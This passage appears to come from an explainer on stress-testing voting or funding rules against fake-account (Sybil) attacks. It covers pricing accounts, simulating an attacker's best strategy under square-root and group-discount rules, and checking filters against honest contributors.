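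Which row to worry about depends on the price of an account. If an account costs $2, 24 accounts cost $48, and the organiser should assume that an attacker will buy them. If each account requires a verified person whose cooperation costs $500, the same attack costs $12,000. Since no useful recommender can withstand unlimited accounts, it makes sense to report the damage for several attack budgets instead of declaring a cap safe.

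The simulated attacker should also use the best strategy the rule allows. Under a square-root rule, the attacker should split tokens into accounts of the most profitable size. Under a group discount, the attacker should spread donations so that they look unconnected. If the organiser filters out suspicious accounts, the attacker should also cast some ordinary votes. The organiser should run the same filter on honest contributors and count how many it removes, then repeat the test with verified people who have agreed on their answers. In the table, 24 such people do as much damage as 24 fake accounts, so the attacker's budget in this test is the number of supporters a campaign could recruit.
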